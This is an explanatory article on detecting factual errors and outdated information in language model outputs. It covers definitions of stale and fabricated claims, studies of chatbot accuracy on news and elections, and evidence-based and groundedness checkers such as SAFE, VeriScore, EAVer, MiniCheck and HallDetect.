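# Detecting factual errors and outdated information in language model outputs

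## What counts as an error, and what counts as out of date

Error detection for language models means finding false statements in a model's output. Some of these statements were never true, and others were once true but are now out of date. Outdated statements are harder to catch in one respect, because sources from when they were true, such as old newspapers, will confirm them.

A large language model is a program that continues text. During training, its developer runs it over a very large body of writing, much of it from the web, and adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters, so that the model gives a high probability to the word or word fragment that comes next. To answer a question, the model computes a probability for every possible next word or fragment, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The model does not look up facts during this process. If the training text often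 named Tom Wolf as governor of Pennsylvania, "Tom Wolf" becomes a likely continuation, and it stays likely after Wolf leaves office because the parameters do not change until the developer trains the model again.

The training cutoff is the date after which a model's training data contains little or nothing. The boundary is gradual because people keep writing about a month for years afterwards, so the last months before the cutoff are thinly covered.

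Many products add retrieval, in which a program fetches documents from a search engine or a database and places them in the model's input. The answer then draws on both the documents and the model's parameters, and either can make it wrong. The fetched page may be ten years old, or it may be current but the answer does not match it.

### Definitions

A claim is a single statement in an output that a reader can judge true or false on its own. One sentence often contains several claims. Whether a claim is true can depend on the date, so the definitions include dates. Here, *a(q, t)* is the right answer to question *q* on date *t*, and *c* is a claim given as an answer to *q*, which a reader receives on date *r*.

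- A factual error is a claim that is false when the reader receives it: *c* differs from *a(q, r)*.
- An outdated (or stale) claim is a factual error that was true at an earlier date: *c* differs from *a(q, r)* but equals *a(q, t)* for some *t* before *r*.
- A fabricated claim is a factual error that was never true: *c* equals *a(q, t)* for no date up to *r*.
- An ungrounded claim is one that the documents supplied to the model do not support. Its truth does not enter into it.

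Every factual error is either outdated or fabricated. Grounding is separate from accuracy, since both true and false claims can be grounded or ungrounded.

Formal work on hallucination tends to leave out the date. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) presents a definition from computability theory in which a function *f* gives the sole correct output *f(s)* for each input string *s*. A model counts as hallucinating if, after any finite amount of training, its output still differs from *f(s)* for at least one *s*. But the correct output for the string "Who is the governor of Pennsylvania?" changed in January 2023. Adding the date as a second argument to the function fixes this. The same framework yields a proof that every computable model errs on some *f*, but the proof constructs *f* to contradict the model, so it doesn't estimate how often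 real models err.

### A sample answer

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how Pennsylvania is governed and receives this:

> The capital of Pennsylvania is Harrisburg. The governor is Tom Wolf. The state legislature, the General Assembly, has 203 members, according to the 2021 Keystone Statehouse Census.

| Claim | Right answer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The capital is Harrisburg | Harrisburg, since 1812 | Correct |
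| The governor is Tom Wolf | Josh Shapiro, who succeeded Wolf in January 2023 | Outdated |
| The General Assembly has 203 members | 253: 203 in the House and 50 in the Senate | Fabricated |
| The 2021 Keystone Statehouse Census gives that number | No such report exists | Fabricated |

The wrong number seems to be the size of one chamber rather than the whole legislature. The claim still counts as fabricated because the definition depends on whether it was ever true, not how the mistake happened. But the mix-up matters to a checker because many genuine documents put "203 members" close to "Pennsylvania".

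### Hard cases

Suppose the model had received a document about Pennsylvania's budget that never mentions the state capital. The claim "The capital is Harrisburg" would then be true but ungrounded. Whether a detector should flag it depends on the product. A summary of a contract or a patient's record should add nothing to the original, while a general answer can draw on common knowledge.

The reverse case is a false claim that the document supports. A 2021 state web page lists Wolf as governor, and an answer that repeats it is grounded but wrong. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study of chatbots' news answers by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU, an association of public broadcasters), gives a real example. Asked in 2025 whether bird flu was a worry, Microsoft's Copilot wrote "A vaccine trial is underway in Oxford", based on a BBC article from 2006.

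A claim that states its own date, such as "In 2022 the governor was Tom Wolf", can be wrong but cannot become outdated, because the date fixes the time *t* at which the claim is judged. Even when true, it can still mislead. A user who asks who the governor is and gets only that sentence may well conclude that Wolf still holds the office.

Whether a sentence is outdated can also change more than once. "Donald Trump is president" was true in 2020, outdated in 2022 and true again from January 2025. An "outdated" label is therefore meaningful only with the date on which someone applied it.

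Death tolls are also hard to classify, because the official count rises for weeks after an earthquake. An early figure is outdated if the question is what the authorities currently report, but fabricated if the question is how many people died, since it was never right. The EBU study asked chatbots a question of this kind about the 2025 earthquake in Myanmar, and 47% of the answers had significant problems, even excluding problems with sourcing.

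Splitting an answer into claims can also change the verdict. In June 2025, Google's Gemini was asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space. It answered that this was "a misconception" and that no astronauts were currently stranded. The second claim was true, but the first was false because two astronauts had spent just over nine months on the International Space Station instead of eight days. A checker that tested only the second claim would have passed the answer.

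### What "hallucination" covers

Most research calls these errors "hallucinations", a term whose meaning has changed over time. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) traces its history. In early work on text generation, it meant output unfaithful to a supplied source. Later work used it for output that was false about the world, and then for output that conflicted with instructions or logic. In the terms used above, it first meant ungrounded claims and later also covered factual errors. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) combines several senses in one definition, which covers content that is factually incorrect, contradicts itself or is fabricated without a reliable basis.

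More specific terms are not used consistently either. Cossio separates factuality (correctness about the world) from faithfulness (adherence to the input), which matches the split between truth and grounding. Surveys also use two older terms, intrinsic and extrinsic. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the input, for example when an article reports that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019 and the summary states that the regulator rejected it. The meaning of "extrinsic" is less settled. Cossio defines it as inconsistent with training data or reality, while Kim and colleagues define it as introducing information that nobody can verify from the source. The true but ungrounded sentence about Harrisburg is therefore an extrinsic hallucination under Kim and colleagues' definition but not a hallucination under Cossio's.

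Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title, from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025, and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 agreed that researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty (an "I don't know" or a hedged guess), and four said they had done so in their own work. Kim and colleagues propose reserving the word for confident wrong answers, then sorting those by whether the model ever answers correctly when the question is reworded.

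That test is useful, but it sorts errors by whether the model can produce the fact, not by whether the fact has changed. Among the causes they give for errors that no rewording repairs is a training cutoff that leaves the model without current information. An answer that names a former governor as the current one can therefore fall in the same class as an invented report. A published "hallucination rate" may include stale claims, exclude them or count true statements as failures, and readers can tell which only from the paper's definition.

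### How often deployed chatbots get facts wrong

Two large tests of products in public use suggest how common errors and outdated answers are. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, a nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG), commissioned a test of seven products: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that the testers took their questions word for word from Google's most common autocomplete suggestions. They covered every candidate in 63 competitive races and had collected 151,872 answers by late October.

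In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate on a stated fact, and 5.9% contained an error that could make someone lose their vote, such as a wrong deadline or a missing step. Across questions of all kinds, 5.1% of answers had at least one clear factual error. On voting questions, one in three of Claude's answers was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's.

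McQue's story on the problem for the US public radio network NPR, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), cites survey results in which about half of American adults used chatbots and some 42% of those users searched for information with them. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), drawing on NPR's story, reports that Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that part of the test ran through its developer interface, where some safeguards may have been inactive. IFPG replied that an internal comparison of the two routes had given comparable results. The objection applies only to Claude's figure. Gardner also does not give the size of the October sample, so the margin of error for the differences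 between products is unknown.

In the older and broader EBU and BBC study, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions that audiences had asked to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025, in 14 languages. They rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context and the handling of opinion. The EBU reported at least one significant problem in 45% of answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%. This category includes claims that the cited page does not support, so it is roughly a measure of grounding. Significant accuracy problems affected 20% of answers, ranging from 18% to 22% across the four products.

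Outdated information was among the most common accuracy problems. Weeks after Pope Francis died in April 2025, answers from three of the four products still named him as the current pope, and Copilot's answer also gave the date of his death. A ChatGPT answer still named Olaf Scholz as German chancellor. Some of these errors came from old sources, but others appeared even though the cited source was correct. For example, one Gemini answer treated Donald Trump's re-election as a future possibility while citing a White House page.

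The figures describe mid-2025, and the models behind those answers are now several generations old. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with a significant accuracy problem had already fallen from 31% in December 2024 to 25% six months later. The questions also asked the chatbots to use the broadcaster's material where possible, which may have caused some of the sourcing failures. The voting test is the better guide to current products, but it covers a narrow subject where rules differ by state and change between elections.

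Neither study separates outdated claims from claims that were never true. IFPG's 13.9% covers "outdated or inaccurate" answers, and the 20% in EBU (2025), the press release for the broadcasters' study, covers both hallucinated details and outdated information. Both studies also count answers rather than individual claims, which makes a large difference for long answers. If 2% of claims are wrong and errors are independent, an answer with ten claims has an 18% chance of containing at least one error.

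### Measuring a detector

A detector is a program that scores how likely a claim, passage or answer is to be wrong. Its operator chooses a threshold, and the detector flags everything that scores above it. Recall is the share of errors that the detector flags. The false alarm rate is the share of correct claims that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged claims that are wrong. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen error above a randomly chosen correct claim. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect.

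A detector's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, depends on how common errors are. Suppose a detector has a recall of 80% and a false alarm rate of 10%. If 50 of 1,000 items are wrong, which is close to IFPG's rate for questions of all kinds, it flags 40 of the errors and 95 of the 950 correct items, for a precision of 30%. On voting questions, with 139 errors per 1,000, it flags about 111 errors and 86 correct items, and its precision rises to 56%. Its AUROC can be the same in both cases, so a detector with a high AUROC can still give mostly false warnings if the model it checks is usually right.

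## Checking claims against outside evidence

The most direct way to find a false claim is to look it up. An evidence-based checker takes a finished answer, searches the web or an encyclopedia for each claim, and compares the claim with what the search returns. It can catch claims that became outdated after the model's training cutoff, because search engines keep adding new pages. Many of its mistakes start in the search for documents, a step that a checker can skip when the user supplies them.

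### From an answer to verdicts

Published systems differ in detail, but most of them share six steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into claims.
2. It rewrites each claim so that a reader could understand it without the rest of the answer, replacing pronouns and adding missing names, places and dates.
3. It discards whatever nobody could verify, such as opinions and advice.
4. A program turns each remaining claim into one or more search queries and collects the results, usually the short excerpts that a search engine displays.
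5. A language model reads the claim beside the results and gives a verdict: supported, contradicted or not enough information.
6. A formula combines the verdicts into a score for the whole answer.

If every step works, the sample answer about Pennsylvania comes out like this:

| Claim after rewriting | What the search finds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of Pennsylvania is Harrisburg | State web pages that name Harrisburg | Supported |
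| The governor of Pennsylvania on the date of the answer is Tom Wolf | Reports that Josh Shapiro took office in January 2023 | Contradicted |
| The Pennsylvania General Assembly has 203 members | Pages that list 203 representatives and 50 senators | Contradicted |
| The 2021 Keystone Statehouse Census gives the number of members as 203 | Nothing about any such report | Not enough information |

The second verdict depends on the rewriting step. "The governor is Tom Wolf" lacks a state and a date, and a checker that adds only the state will find eight years of news stories in which Wolf is governor. The fourth claim stays undecided even after a perfect search, because people don't publish pages saying that a made-up report does not exist.

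### Turning verdicts into a score

The simplest score is factual precision, the share of an answer's claims that the evidence supports. (It describes an answer, whereas the precision of a detector describes its flags.) If an answer contains *T* claims and the evidence supports *S* of them, then

*P* = *S* / *T*

The evidence supports one of the four claims in the sample answer, so its factual precision is 25%.

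A model could score 100% by making one safe claim and stopping. F1 at K counters this by fixing a number *K* of supported claims that a full answer should contain. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, define recall at K and then take its harmonic mean with precision:

*R*(*K*) = min(1, *S* / *K*)

F1@*K* = 2 × *P* × *R*(*K*) / (*P* + *R*(*K*))

With *K* = 4, the sample answer has a recall of 25% and an F1 of 25%. An answer consisting only of "The capital is Harrisburg" would have a precision of 100%, a recall of 25% and an F1 of 40%. With *K* = 20, the F1 scores fall to 8% and 10%, so an answer with three bad claims out of four scores almost as well as one with no errors.

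Amatya and colleagues retrained one model with five published methods for making output more factual and found almost no significant gains over the original. Changing the evidence source, *K* or the judging model affected the scores more than any of the five methods did. They also found that irrelevant claims can raise the usual scores, because a supported claim counts even if it has nothing to do with the question. Removing these claims lowered factual precision by 4 to 15 percentage points among models that answered at length.

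The formulas also give every claim the same weight. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) collected 1,913 claims from chatbot answers to questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media. Only a quarter of the claims answered the question directly, and the rest were supplementary. All six language models they tested as checkers were 4 to 12 points less accurate on the direct answers than on the supplementary claims, although the gap was statistically significant for only three. An average over all claims therefore overstates how well a checker handles the part of the answer that the user asked for.

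### From FEVER to VeriScore

The three verdicts come from FEVER, a benchmark that Thorne and colleagues released in 2018, before chatbots were in wide use. Annotators wrote about 185,000 short claims, mostly by altering sentences from Wikipedia, and labeled each one as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. A system had to find the relevant Wikipedia sentences and give the same label as the annotators. The claims were already single sentences, so FEVER needed no splitting step.

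Min and colleagues introduced FActScore in 2023 to check biographies written by language models. It splits a biography into "atomic facts", short sentences with one piece of information each, and checks them against Wikipedia. It then reports factual precision, the share of these facts that Wikipedia supports. The method works for people with a Wikipedia article but has no evidence for most other subjects.

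In 2024, Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, and a metric called F1 at K. SAFE replaced Wikipedia with Google Search as the source of evidence and added steps to rewrite vague references and drop claims irrelevant to the question. It agreed with crowdsourced human raters on 72% of about 16,000 claims. In a random sample of 100 disagreements, Wei and colleagues judged SAFE to be right in 76. The raters had used only Wikipedia, which may explain some of their errors. SAFE cost less than a twentieth as much as the raters.

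SAFE cost less than human checkers but was slow for an automated method. In *EAVer*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) count up to 13 calls for a single claim: two to rewrite it and test its relevance, five to write queries, five to Google and one for the verdict. VeriScore, which Song, Kim and Iyyer published later in 2024, shortened the process. It reads neighboring sentences as it splits the text, so it can extract self-contained claims in one pass, and it keeps only verifiable ones. Song, Kim and Iyyer objected that SAFE's relevance filter also discarded many verifiable claims.

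### Faster checkers

VeriScore still handled claims one at a time. *VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that such methods can take more than 100 seconds per answer. Its replacement gathers the search results first, then uses one fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters to extract and judge all the claims together. It ran 6.6 times as fast as VeriScore. The two systems' scores correlated at 0.80 for individual answers and 0.94 for averages over all of a model's answers, so the faster version is a better substitute for ranking models than for judging one answer.

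FaStFact (Wan and colleagues, 2025) reduces searches by relying on the checking model's own knowledge where it can. For the remaining claims, it opens whole web pages. In tests reported in *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) with GPT-4o-mini as the underlying model, FaStFact fetched evidence 4.7 times per answer, compared with 34 searches for VeriScore and 94 for SAFE. On sentences that both FaStFact and VeriScore covered, FaStFact's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on supported and on unsupported sentences) was 65%, compared with 74% for VeriScore.

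Zheng and colleagues built EAVer to reduce the number of searches without that loss. Claims in the same answer often concern the same person or event, and in the older systems between 24% and 67% of the links returned for an answer were repeats. EAVer is a small model trained on 1,447 worked demonstrations by a much larger model, Claude Opus 4.8. It groups claims about the same subject and rates its confidence in each. If it is highly confident about every claim in a group, it gives the verdicts without searching. Otherwise it searches, writes a short note on what it found and uses that note for the whole group.

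They compared it with the older systems, which ran on GPT-4.1, using 6,954 human-labeled claims. Recall here is the share of unsupported claims that the checker flagged, out of those it had extracted. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims, so the more common label does not dominate.

| Checker | Searches per answer | Recall | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 36 | 53% | 65% |
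| SAFE | 107 | 34% | 62% |
| VeriScore | 19 | 50% | 61% |
| VeriFastScore | 16 | 64% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no search | 0 | 58% | 72% |
| EAVer (8 billion parameters) | 3 | 64% | 74% |

Even the best of these missed more than a third of the unsupported claims. Claude Opus 4.8 did well without any search partly because it is a newer model than GPT-4.1, but on the study's other test set its recall without search was only 31%.

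Skipping searches is risky for outdated claims. A checking model with old training data may be highly confident that Tom Wolf is governor and approve the claim without looking. Even among claims in general, accuracy did not rise steadily with confidence. EAVer's verdicts were right for 85% of claims with high confidence, 67% with medium and 80% with low. Zheng and colleagues suggest that half-familiar claims lead to vague queries. For "Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922", a search returns pages that mention both the 1921 prize and its presentation a year later, and the checker can easily confuse the two.

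### Splitting that changes the meaning

A claim can change meaning when a program extracts it from its sentence. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, give the example of a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles in which one guest, John Smith, supported government regulations. If the program reduces this to "John Smith supports government regulations", a search could find Smith opposing regulation of healthcare, and the checker would reject a correct sentence. A checker can also accept a claim based on irrelevant evidence. For example, "Miller has been described as the architect of Trump's controversial immigration policies" can shrink to "Miller has been described as an architect", which a page about a building designer named Miller would support.

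Claimify extracts claims from one sentence at a time, in three stages. It first removes the parts that nobody could verify. It then looks for ambiguity, such as "next year" with no date, or a sentence about two companies and two achievements that doesn't make clear which company did what. If the question and the surrounding text settle the meaning, Claimify rewrites the sentence accordingly; otherwise, it extracts nothing. Finally, it splits the sentence into claims, putting any context it had to infer in square brackets. In its developers' tests with three language models, Claimify set aside between 2.4% and 5.4% of sentences as impossible to disambiguate, which leaves any clear claims in those sentences unchecked. It outperformed five earlier methods in their evaluation, which compares the verdict on each claim with the verdict on a version that includes all of its context.

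How finely an answer is split also changes its score, even when every claim is extracted accurately. A finer split of the sample answer could add "Pennsylvania has a governor" and "Pennsylvania's legislature is called the General Assembly". Both are true, and including them raises the factual precision of the same text from 25% to 50%.

Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, measured how the method of splitting a text into claims affects the final verdicts. FActScore's prompt produced 22.9 claims per text on average, and the verdicts reached a macro-F1 of 65.5%. VeriScore's prompt, with the same language model and verifier, produced 8.3 claims and reached 69.8%, so moderate splitting clearly beat very fine splitting. A third method, which hardly split the text (1.7 claims), reached 65.9%, but it used different models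 for both splitting and verifying, which makes the comparison less certain. They then trained a splitter with rewards for correct final verdicts and for well-formed claims. It produced 8.1 claims and reached 71.8%, only 2 points more than VeriScore's prompt.

Fine splitting does harm partly because, in those tests, a sentence counted as supported only if all of its pieces did. If a verifier wrongly rejects 5% of true claims, and its mistakes are independent, it will reject 34% of true sentences split into eight pieces.

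When a checker treats several details as one claim, a single wrong detail fails the whole claim. For example, "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments" scores zero even if only the year is wrong. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) searches for evidence on the whole claim but scores its core and each qualifier separately. On 157 biographies with human ratings, its scores differed from the human ratings by an average of 8.2 percentage points, compared with 9.0 for VeriScore using the same language model.

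ElementCheck avoids splitting sentences when it can. It lists the people, places and things in a sentence and notes which ones the sentence links. If the links form a compact network, it checks the sentence whole. If the network is long or falls into separate parts, it checks each link. Wang and colleagues tested it on 2,468 sentences that VeriScore and FaStFact also covered. With three labels, it reached a balanced accuracy of 57%, against 52% for VeriScore. With two labels, both scored about 74%. Keeping sentences whole therefore seems to help mainly in separating contradicted claims from undecided ones.

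### Searches that do not settle the claim

Searches for evidence rarely return nothing. Niwa and colleagues gave their annotators an average of 9.4 web pages per claim, and only 2 of the 1,913 claims had none. The annotators still marked 29% of claims "not enough information" because the pages were on the right topic but did not show whether the claim was true.

Even when the evidence exists, the checker has to spot it. The same study gave models the exact passage that had decided each label, then a longer extract of that page, and finally excerpts from up to ten candidate pages. GPT-5.1's macro-F1 over three labels fell from 0.78 to 0.72 and then 0.71, compared with 0.56 when it had no evidence. The weakest model's score fell from 0.68 to 0.52. Live searches are harder because they may not return the deciding passage, which was always among the excerpts in this test.

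In tests by Wang and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini caught fewer unsupported sentences when it had more text to check them against. It flagged only 16% of them with ten search excerpts per sentence, 11% with twenty, and 9% with passages from full web pages, perhaps because the additional text contained more irrelevant material. A second search aimed at the undecided part of the sentence raised the share it flagged to 52%, but also raised the false alarm rate from about 5% to 11%. Restricting the second search to sentences with a complicated structure cut its use from 59% of sentences to 21%, and the model still flagged 56% of the unsupported sentences.

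A more expensive fix is to read sources as a researcher would. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) built a checker, DeepFact-Eval, for long research reports, whose claims often rest on several papers. It plans a set of queries, summarizes the documents it finds, runs follow-up queries on each document and searches again if the evidence is too thin. With GPT-4.1, it gave the right verdict on 83% of claims, compared with 56% for SAFE using the same model. It cost $1.16 per claim. Checking claims in groups of ten reduced the cost to $0.21 per claim but lowered accuracy to 76%.

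That comparison is somewhat biased toward DeepFact-Eval. The benchmark's labels had gone through several rounds of revision, and in two of them DeepFact-Eval itself proposed the changes for experts to accept or reject. The resulting labels will tend to match its judgments more than SAFE's.

### Searches that return the error

People copy claims from one web page to another, so many pages can repeat a false claim that came from a single source. The number of matching pages is then weak evidence that the claim is true. Outdated claims have even more apparent support, from all the pages that people wrote while the claims were true.

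A checker can guard against unreliable evidence by restricting its sources. Niwa and colleagues accepted evidence from only 1,397 web domains, mainly of governments, universities, established companies and news organizations, and excluded anonymous blogs. A checker can also go to the origin of a statement. CAAFC, which Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026) modeled on the work of professional fact-checkers, searches primary sources, such as official records or a politician's own posts, before news reports. It also looks for evidence with a date, both from the time of the claim and from the present.

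An example from CAAFC shows how hard it is to check claims against outside evidence. AVeriTeC, a benchmark of real-world claims, includes the claim that the US Surgeon General previously said masks were not effective in preventing the public from catching the coronavirus. It labeled the claim true based on evidence from 2020. CAAFC's search found a 2021 newspaper timeline, which explained that officials had discouraged people from buying masks to protect hospital supplies. Three language models then judged the claim false, and CAAFC presents this as newer evidence correcting an old label. But the old label was right, because the Surgeon General, Jerome Adams, had tweeted almost exactly those words in February 2020. The search missed that tweet, which was the primary source.

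Giving a verifier the full answer under review can make it more likely to accept the answer's errors. In Niwa and colleagues' tests, one open model labeled 54% of claims as supported when it was given the claim, its date and the deciding passage. When it was also given the question and the full answer, it labeled 93% as supported, despite an instruction to use that text only for resolving references. All four open models became much less accurate with the added text, while GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 changed little. A pipeline built on a smaller model is therefore safer if it rewrites each claim so that it can be understood on its own, then leaves the answer out of the verifier's input.

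Telling the verifier today's date had mixed results as a way to catch outdated claims. Although the answers to 46% of the questions in that study could change over time, stating the date altered macro-F1 by at most 0.06, and the difference was significant for only three of the six models. The date does not help much if the search results are also old, so the age of sources needs to be checked separately.

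### When "not enough information" counts as false

Many scores allow only two outcomes, supported or not, so an undecided claim counts as an error. In Niwa and colleagues' data, 929 claims were supported, 250 refuted and 559 undecided. The error rate is 47% if undecided claims count as errors and 21% if they are excluded.

Labeling a claim "unsupported" whenever the search finds no evidence for it also hides the weaknesses of the search. On the research reports that Huang and colleagues studied, SAFE marked as supported only 41% of the claims that the benchmark listed as supported, and VeriScore only 37%. Their false alarm rates were around 60%, mostly because the search excerpts did not contain the evidence. A reader who saw only the scores would have concluded that the reports were full of errors.

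An obvious solution is to keep all three verdicts through to the final result. CAAFC labels a passage with several claims false if any claim is false, unverifiable if none is false but at least one is undecided, and true otherwise. For the sample answer, a three-way report would list one supported claim, two contradicted and one undecided, which is more informative than a factual precision of 25%.

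Discarding undecided claims would be a mistake, though, because invented sources such as the Keystone Statehouse Census nearly always end up in this group. Ignoring that claim would raise the sample answer's score from 25% to 33%. In *FINEVERIFY*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested ways to score missing evidence in a related task, where a program chose the best of several answers to a hard search question by checking each requirement in the question. Using GPT-5-mini on one benchmark, the program chose correctly for 60.5% of questions when a requirement with no evidence scored 0, 61% when it scored 0.5, and 50.5% when it scored 1, the same as a supported requirement. The near tie between 0 and 0.5 may not hold for factual precision, because the score itself must be accurate, whereas choosing the best answer only requires ranking the answers correctly.

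### Agreement with people, and errors in human labels

The best checkers now come close to human ratings when they give an overall score on familiar material. Liu and colleagues found correlations of 0.89 to 0.91 between TriQua's scores and human ratings of biographies across five language models. The biographies were easy to check in one respect, because every subject had a Wikipedia article that served as evidence. Checkers agree less well with humans on individual claims. EAVer had the highest macro-F1 in its comparison on human-labeled claims from the open web, at 74%, and DeepFact-Eval, running on GPT-5, reached 87% accuracy on research reports.

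Some of the remaining disagreement comes from wrong or ambiguous labels. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, reviewed 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks in which a model judges a statement against a given document. They found that 6.7% had the wrong label and another 9.1% were ambiguous. In one ambiguous example, the document said "Red Devils" and the statement said "United", which only a football fan would know are the same club. People re-examined only the examples where at least one of four language models disagreed with the label and gave convincing reasons, so the true error rate may be higher. After the corrections, a small specialized checker fell from second place to fifth among nine models.

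Human labels are least reliable for the hardest claims. Huang and colleagues asked specialists with PhD-level training to check claims from reports in their own fields, and included hidden test claims with known answers. The specialists got 60.8% of the test claims right. Four in five test claims contained a deliberate error, so rejecting all the test claims would have scored about 80%. These figures imply that the specialists missed between about a quarter and a half of the deliberate errors.

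The specialists did much better as reviewers. In three further rounds, an automated checker challenged the existing labels with evidence, and the specialists decided whether the label or the checker was right. This raised their accuracy on the hidden claims to 90.9%. In a breakdown of these decisions, the specialist fixed a mistake after a correct challenge in 22% of cases and abandoned a correct verdict after a wrong challenge in 3%.

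Huang and colleagues also reviewed the cases where DeepFact-Eval disagreed with the labels in two older benchmarks. Its estimated accuracy rose from 85% to 95% on the benchmark of scientific claims and from 82% to 93% on the benchmark of chatbot answers. The revised figures are probably a little too high, because the review covered only disagreements, so any claim that both the checker and the label got wrong still counts as correct.

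## Checking an answer against the documents it was given

When a user uploads a contract to summarize, or a retrieval system has already fetched some pages, a checker only has to decide whether those documents support the answer. This is called groundedness checking.

### Entailment classifiers

The basic tool is an entailment classifier, a model that takes two texts and estimates the probabilities that the first entails the second (a reader who accepts the first should accept the second), contradicts it, or does neither, which is called neutral. In a groundedness check, the first text is the document and the second is the claim. For example, the sentence "Pennsylvania's House has 203 members and its Senate has 50" entails "The Senate has 50 members", contradicts "The House has 253 members", and is neutral toward a claim about the state capital.

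Many checkers merge "contradicts" and "neutral" into a single label, unsupported. Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024), in *MiniCheck*, define a checker as a function *M*(*D*, *c*) that returns 1 if document *D* supports claim *c* and 0 otherwise. The underlying model gives a score, usually between 0 and 1, and they count anything above 0.5 as support. With several documents, a claim passes if any one of them supports it:

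*M*(*c*) = max over *j* of *M*(*D*ⱼ, *c*)

A claim that combines facts from two documents fails under this rule unless the program joins the documents first. The rule also accepts a false claim if just one document out of ten supports it.

### How developers train a checker

Older entailment datasets mostly pair one short text with another. One widely used classifier, a version of the language model DeBERTa-v3, was trained on 885,242 such pairs. Checking a model's output is harder because a single sentence can contain several facts that have to be checked against different parts of a long document.

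Tang and colleagues therefore generated harder examples with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4:

1. Split a human-written claim into separate facts.
2. For each fact, write two sentences that establish it only in combination. For "The bridge is older than the tunnel", these could be "The bridge opened in 1931" and "The tunnel opened in 1940".
3. Write a document that includes all of these sentences. It supports the claim.
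4. Write the document again without one of the sentences. If GPT-4 confirms that the fact no longer follows, this version doesn't support the claim.

The same claim appears with both labels, so a model has to read the document and can't rely on the claim's wording. A second method summarizes parts of real documents and deletes sentences one at a time. The two methods produced 14,000 examples, and Tang and colleagues added 21,000 from an older dataset. Their best model, with 770 million parameters, reached an average balanced accuracy of 74.7% on ten datasets, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4. Checking about 13,000 claims cost $0.24 with the small model and $107 with GPT-4.

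Another approach is to put errors into the claim and leave the document unchanged. *InFi-Check* (Bai, Si and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to plant errors in correct summaries in nine ways, such as swapping two names, reversing cause and effect, or changing "The company forecast growth" to "The company grew". Because the type and location of each error are recorded, the examples can be used to train a checker to name the type of error, quote the evidence and suggest a correction. On 519 test examples, the resulting checkers identified the type of error with a balanced accuracy of 91% to 92%, against 49% for GPT-5. But the errors in the training and test data were produced by the same methods. On FRANK, an older collection of errors that summarization models actually made, one of the checkers scored 77.2% at telling faithful from unfaithful summaries, against 76.5% for GPT-5.

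### HallDetect, step by step

*Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) describes HallDetect, a checker that runs on one consumer graphics card. A language model with 7 to 9 billion parameters first copies up to ten claims from the answer, and any claims after the tenth go unchecked. The model is instructed not to rephrase or correct the claims, because a correction would hide the error.

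HallDetect then divides the document into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 pieces and keeps all of them, up to 31 in total. For an 800-word article, the pieces range from the full text to passages of about 50 words. The large pieces keep together evidence that is spread across the article, and the small ones isolate a sentence that would be hard to pick out from the full text.

The DeBERTa-v3 classifier compares every claim *c* with every piece *k*. The claim's score is its best support minus its strongest contradiction, which may come from different pieces:

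*Score*(*c*) = max over *k* of *P*(entails | *k*, *c*) − max over *k* of *P*(contradicts | *k*, *c*)

A geometric mean combines the scores of the *n* claims into a hallucination score for the answer:

*H* = 1 − (*Score*(*c*₁) × … × *Score*(*c*ₙ))^(1/*n*)

If any claim scores zero or less, HallDetect sets *H* to 1. It flags the answer when *H* is at least 0.5.

Oukelmoun and colleagues illustrate this with an article about a city's transit plan, which the mayor promotes and one council member votes against. The probabilities are invented for the example.

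| Claim in the summary | Best support | Strongest contradiction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The council approved a $4.2 million plan to extend the light-rail line | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.89 |
| Mayor Ortiz opposed the expansion | 0.18 | 0.86 | −0.68 |
| The new stations will feature underground parking | 0.06 | 0.21 | −0.15 |

The claim about the mayor is enough to flag the summary, however well the article supports the rest. HallDetect's developers chose this rule for audits, where a missed error is worse than a false alarm. The formula is stricter than their description, which says that one confidently contradicted claim flags the whole answer. Because the cutoff is zero, the claim about parking would also flag the summary, even though the article never mentions parking.

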